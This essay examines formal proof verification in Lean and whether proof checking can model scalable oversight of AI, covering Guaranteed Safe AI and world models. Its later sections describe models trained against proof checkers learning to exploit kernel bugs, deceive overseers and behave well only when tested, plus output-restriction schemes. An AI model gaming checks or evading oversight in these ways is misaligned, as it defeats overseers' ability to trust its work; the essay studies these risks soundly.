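A formal proof can verify a theorem without verifying the argument in the paper that usually accompanies it, though readers may assume the computer has checked that argument too. Flyspeck, for example, verified the theorem but not the original proof. Hales distinguishes between "scribes", who copy an existing proof faithfully into a proof assistant, and "revisionists", who rebuild it, and calls himself a revisionist. The team put considerable work into keeping the formal proof in line with the new text. They gave lemmas random seven-letter codes, such as OUIJTWY, that appear in both versions, so a reader of the book can find a lemma's formal counterpart.

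AI systems often have no reason to do that work. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a successful Lean check may be no evidence that the accompanying written proof is correct. For example, they gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. Its next step, that both factors are nonnegative, is also wrong when x is less than 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the proof they had supplied is still wrong.

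Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the way autoformalization typically works. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. The process doesn't reward staying close to the written proof, and if that proof is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives up to order m using four further derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on a quantity involving the fluid's pressure, by a substantially different argument. They do not claim that the written proof contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

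That concession limits what follows from their examples. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that once people have confirmed that a Lean statement means what they intended, the correctness of its proof depends only on the kernel. If OpenAI's formal statement is right, fluids can break down in the way the theorem describes, whatever is wrong with the paper. The mismatches matter more to mathematicians who want to use the paper for something else. Anyone who cites the lemma with four derivatives, for example, is relying on a claim that this Lean code has not verified. A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true could also learn a faulty argument.

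Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program. Their result about translation seems less important in practice than their examples, because it rules out a perfect translator for all texts but doesn't rule out a good comparison of one paper with its Lean code. When they asked ChatGPT about the lemma on derivatives, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes, although they describe checking such findings by hand as slow and delicate.

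One remedy is to formalize each step of a proof as well as its conclusion. If a written proof derives b from a, and then c from b, a Lean proof that a implies c does not show that either step is valid, as *FaithSieve* (2026) points out. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system whose instructions require the Lean code to include each intermediate lemma in the text, and the main proof to use those lemmas where the text does. Formalizing the steps can reveal errors that checking only the theorem would miss. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a step-by-step formalization of Euclid's geometry exposed a missing citation in one of his proofs and refuted a false claim in a proof written by AI.

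## Whether proof checking can be a model for overseeing AI reasoning

Mathematicians now accept some theorems whose proofs no person has read in full. AI systems also produce plans, programs and scientific arguments that people struggle to check, so some researchers hope to extend the same method to those. Their argument has three premises:

1. An untrusted source, such as an AI system, supplies a claim together with a proof.
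2. A small program that people do trust checks every step of the proof.
3. People need to understand only the claim.

If all three hold, people can rely on reasoning they cannot follow.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) writes, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." He presents this as a form of scalable oversight, the AI safety term for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a very long proof.

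Writers on AI safety seldom cite Flyspeck. The Kepler conjecture comes up more often in discussions of the future of mathematics. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, opens her slides for *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* with Hales's proof and its twelve referees. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* lists the Kepler proof among the forerunners of today's AI-written proofs, and suggests that in future only a "collective mind" of people and AI tools will fully understand the most sophisticated proofs.

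### Length and depth

The Kepler proof was too long to referee, but people could understand it. Hales knew how the whole argument worked, wanted others to check it, and spent years rewriting it so that a computer could. An AI system might instead produce an argument built on ideas that no person has had. Flyspeck is therefore direct evidence only about reasoning that is too long for people to check. It doesn't show whether the method would also work for reasoning that people can't understand.

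A kernel should be able to check the proof itself however difficult the argument is, because it checks one elementary inference at a time and always applies the same rules. Formalization turns an idea that takes a specialist months to absorb into some definitions and a very long series of simple steps. Flyspeck's scripts expand into at least hundreds of millions of these steps. Someone who read a thousand an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 50 years to read each hundred million.

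The Liquid Tensor Experiment comes closer than Flyspeck to testing whether people can check a proof they don't understand. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalize a theorem of his because he still had "small lingering doubts" about the proof. Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. De Moura (2026) writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding it". But Scholze had understood it well enough to write it, so it was not beyond everyone's understanding.

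Turning the reasoning into a formal proof also takes a lot of work. AI can now do most of it, as Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But Hales already had a deductive argument to formalize, and an AI system may not. If it recommends a drug because of patterns in medical data, its reasons may be good, but they can't be rewritten as a proof that the drug works.

The statement being proved can also be hard to understand. Flyspeck's formal statement is easy to review, but Buzzard's post on Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. Mathematicians at least know what the Hodge conjecture is supposed to mean, so they can compare the code with that meaning. If an AI system invented a concept and proved a theorem about it, nobody would have an independent idea of what the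 definition should be. People could use such a theorem safely only if it led to a conclusion in terms they already understood. Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of such a conclusion, since its proof uses very advanced concepts but its statement involves only powers of whole numbers.

### Checking and understanding

Many mathematicians object that a checked proof can fail to provide the understanding they most want from mathematics. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, they write, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook.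 They fear that AI companies' rush to produce true-or-false answers will damage this process. One signatory, Pierre Deligne, had said of computer-aided proofs that he believes a proof if he understands it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the Fields medallist Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

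Four weeks later, Hales in effect gave a different answer in a guest post on Tao's blog. He noted that mathematicians had been saying what they value about their subject, and wrote that what matters to him is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

Hales's priority seems more relevant to overseeing AI, because people who depend on a program need it to work, whether or not its proof of correctness teaches them anything. There is also some evidence that ordinary checking of AI-written mathematics misses errors. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, three have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena. A kernel catches this kind of error, but none of the three papers came with Lean code.

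Understanding still matters to oversight, because someone who understands an argument can notice that it answers the wrong question or see where else it would fail. Reading the paper that accompanies a formal proof may not be enough. Bastounis and colleagues showed that Lean may have checked a different argument from the one the paper presents.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replies that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, and that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are already more than any one person can absorb. He writes that interpreting an AI system's output may take "a village of mathematicians", as it does for human work.

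*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares proofs with programs. People happily use neural networks that play chess or recognise cats, although nobody can explain how they work by looking at the numbers inside. This willingness is not very reassuring about oversight, because opaque neural networks are what people are trying to oversee, and because a chess program's mistakes do little harm.

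Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, raises a different doubt in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. That fairly describes most people's position, but this authority is unusually open, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and can use a different kernel.

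### Claims with no formal statement

A more serious limit on the comparison is that most of the claims people want to check are not theorems. "This program never divides by zero" can be made into one, because the rules of the programming language define every term in the formal statement. Suppose a program computes an average by dividing a total by the number of entries in a list. The formal statement is that, for every possible input, the number of entries is not zero when the program reaches the division. This is false and cannot be proved, because the list might be empty. If the programmer makes the program skip the division when the list is empty, the statement becomes true and can be proved.

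There are no such rules for checking a claim like "this plan is safe." Somebody would have to define "safe" mathematically and describe everything the plan might affect. Miranda thinks most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be described formally. Even if he is right, people would still have to write the description and judge whether it was correct.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed proposal for using proofs to oversee AI systems. The scheme has a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of an accident. The AI system can remain a black box,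 as long as the proof covers what it does.

They argue that testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification would be hard to write. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a capable system starts optimising for it, after which it may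 no longer match actual harm.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a version of this idea. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but notes that suitable world models are still hard to build.

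ARIA has since revised *Safeguarded AI*. Under programme director Nora Ammann, ARIA is now funding an open-source toolkit with which large groups of AI agents can produce "formally verified artifacts". The new plan is closer to Flyspeck, because a finished product such as a program can come with its own proof. The programme still includes research on how to model more kinds of system, so the original difficulty remains.

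#### How good the world model has to be

The main criticism is that a proof about a model of the world applies to the world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not make the landing software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a faulty transistor might stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

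Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right without predicting the temperature itself. Where the model's makers are unsure how something will behave, they can include a range of possibilities and require the system to be safe in all of them. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. Several commentators on Dickson's article also thought his standard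 was too strict, since proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain known pathogens could make it safer.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps will then be safe in reality with probability at least

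(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee is about 99 percent if ε is one in 100,000, but about 37 percent if ε is one in 1,000. People have to estimate ε from evidence about how well the model works, because the proof does not supply it.

The proponents' answer is fairly convincing for machines that interact with their surroundings in a few known ways, but much less so for anything that depends on how people behave. A model cautious enough to cover every reader of a chatbot's advice would include people who would misuse almost any advice, so hardly any useful advice would pass the check. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

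Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because a dangerous plan has to work only once, in circumstances the AI system can choose, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The system's own model of the world might also be as hard for people to inspect as the rest of the system.

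#### Smaller claims and human judgment

Proof checking may be more useful for AI safety when the claims to be proved are modest. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and his colleagues started with a neural network that had learned to add, but whose method people could not read. They used an automated tool to extract that method as ordinary Python code, then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data.

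Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the larger proposals, supports using AI to write verified software. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he says this is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that developers who did only this could not compete with those building general-purpose AI.

Other researchers are trying to do without a complete formal statement. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions the prover instead of reading a finished proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends this method to computations that use outside sources, such as human judgment or the web. The method could therefore apply to claims that nobody can fully define, but its answers would be only as reliable as the judgment they were based on.

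### Training against the checker

Flyspeck also used unverified software, such as the linear programming package GLPK. But nobody had trained GLPK to satisfy HOL Light, so its rounding errors were unrelated to any weaknesses in HOL Light's kernel. AI developers, by contrast, can use a proof checker as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the model comes across a bug in the checker, training will make the model more likely to exploit it again. The same applies to a badly worded formal statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

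De Moura argues that this makes the kernel part of AI safety infrastructure. He warns that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut", and proposes a small kernel, several independent kernels and the Comparator tool as safeguards. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted the value of a second checker. Writing just after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. The search that followed produced such cases, because it uncovered further errors that the independent checker nanoda rejected.

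Two specialists in formal methods have since bet $256 on how well these defences will hold. One expects that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator, and that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The other also expects AI systems to try to cheat, but thinks a trick that gets past the kernel will usually show up in another check, because Lean offers so many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. The false Collatz disproof, for example, would have failed other routine tests.

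The bet concerns proofs of important results, which experts will examine closely. Most AI-written proofs will get far less attention, so a flaw in one could go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours. Both bettors also worry that a model that learned through such training to get past a kernel and its human overseers might be good at deceiving people about other things.

Restricting what an AI system can output would give it fewer opportunities for such tricks. In one extreme thought experiment, the AI may output only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof, reports a single 0 or 1, and is then destroyed. A sceptic in the thought experiment agrees that this might be safe but says it would be useless, because people seldom know in advance which theorem they need, and most of the work is thinking of it. If the AI may also suggest theorems, it regains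 a way to influence the people who read them.

Current practice is much less strict. People download and run AI-written proofs on their own computers. Buzzard, however, put Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

The charge of uselessness is also weaker for software than for the grand plans the sceptic had in mind. Programmers already know many properties they want almost any program to have, such as never dividing by zero and never letting one user read another's data. An AI system that only proved that programs had these properties, and fixed the programs that didn't, would be valuable. For a plan to run an economy or cure a disease, people would first have to work out what to ask the AI system to prove.
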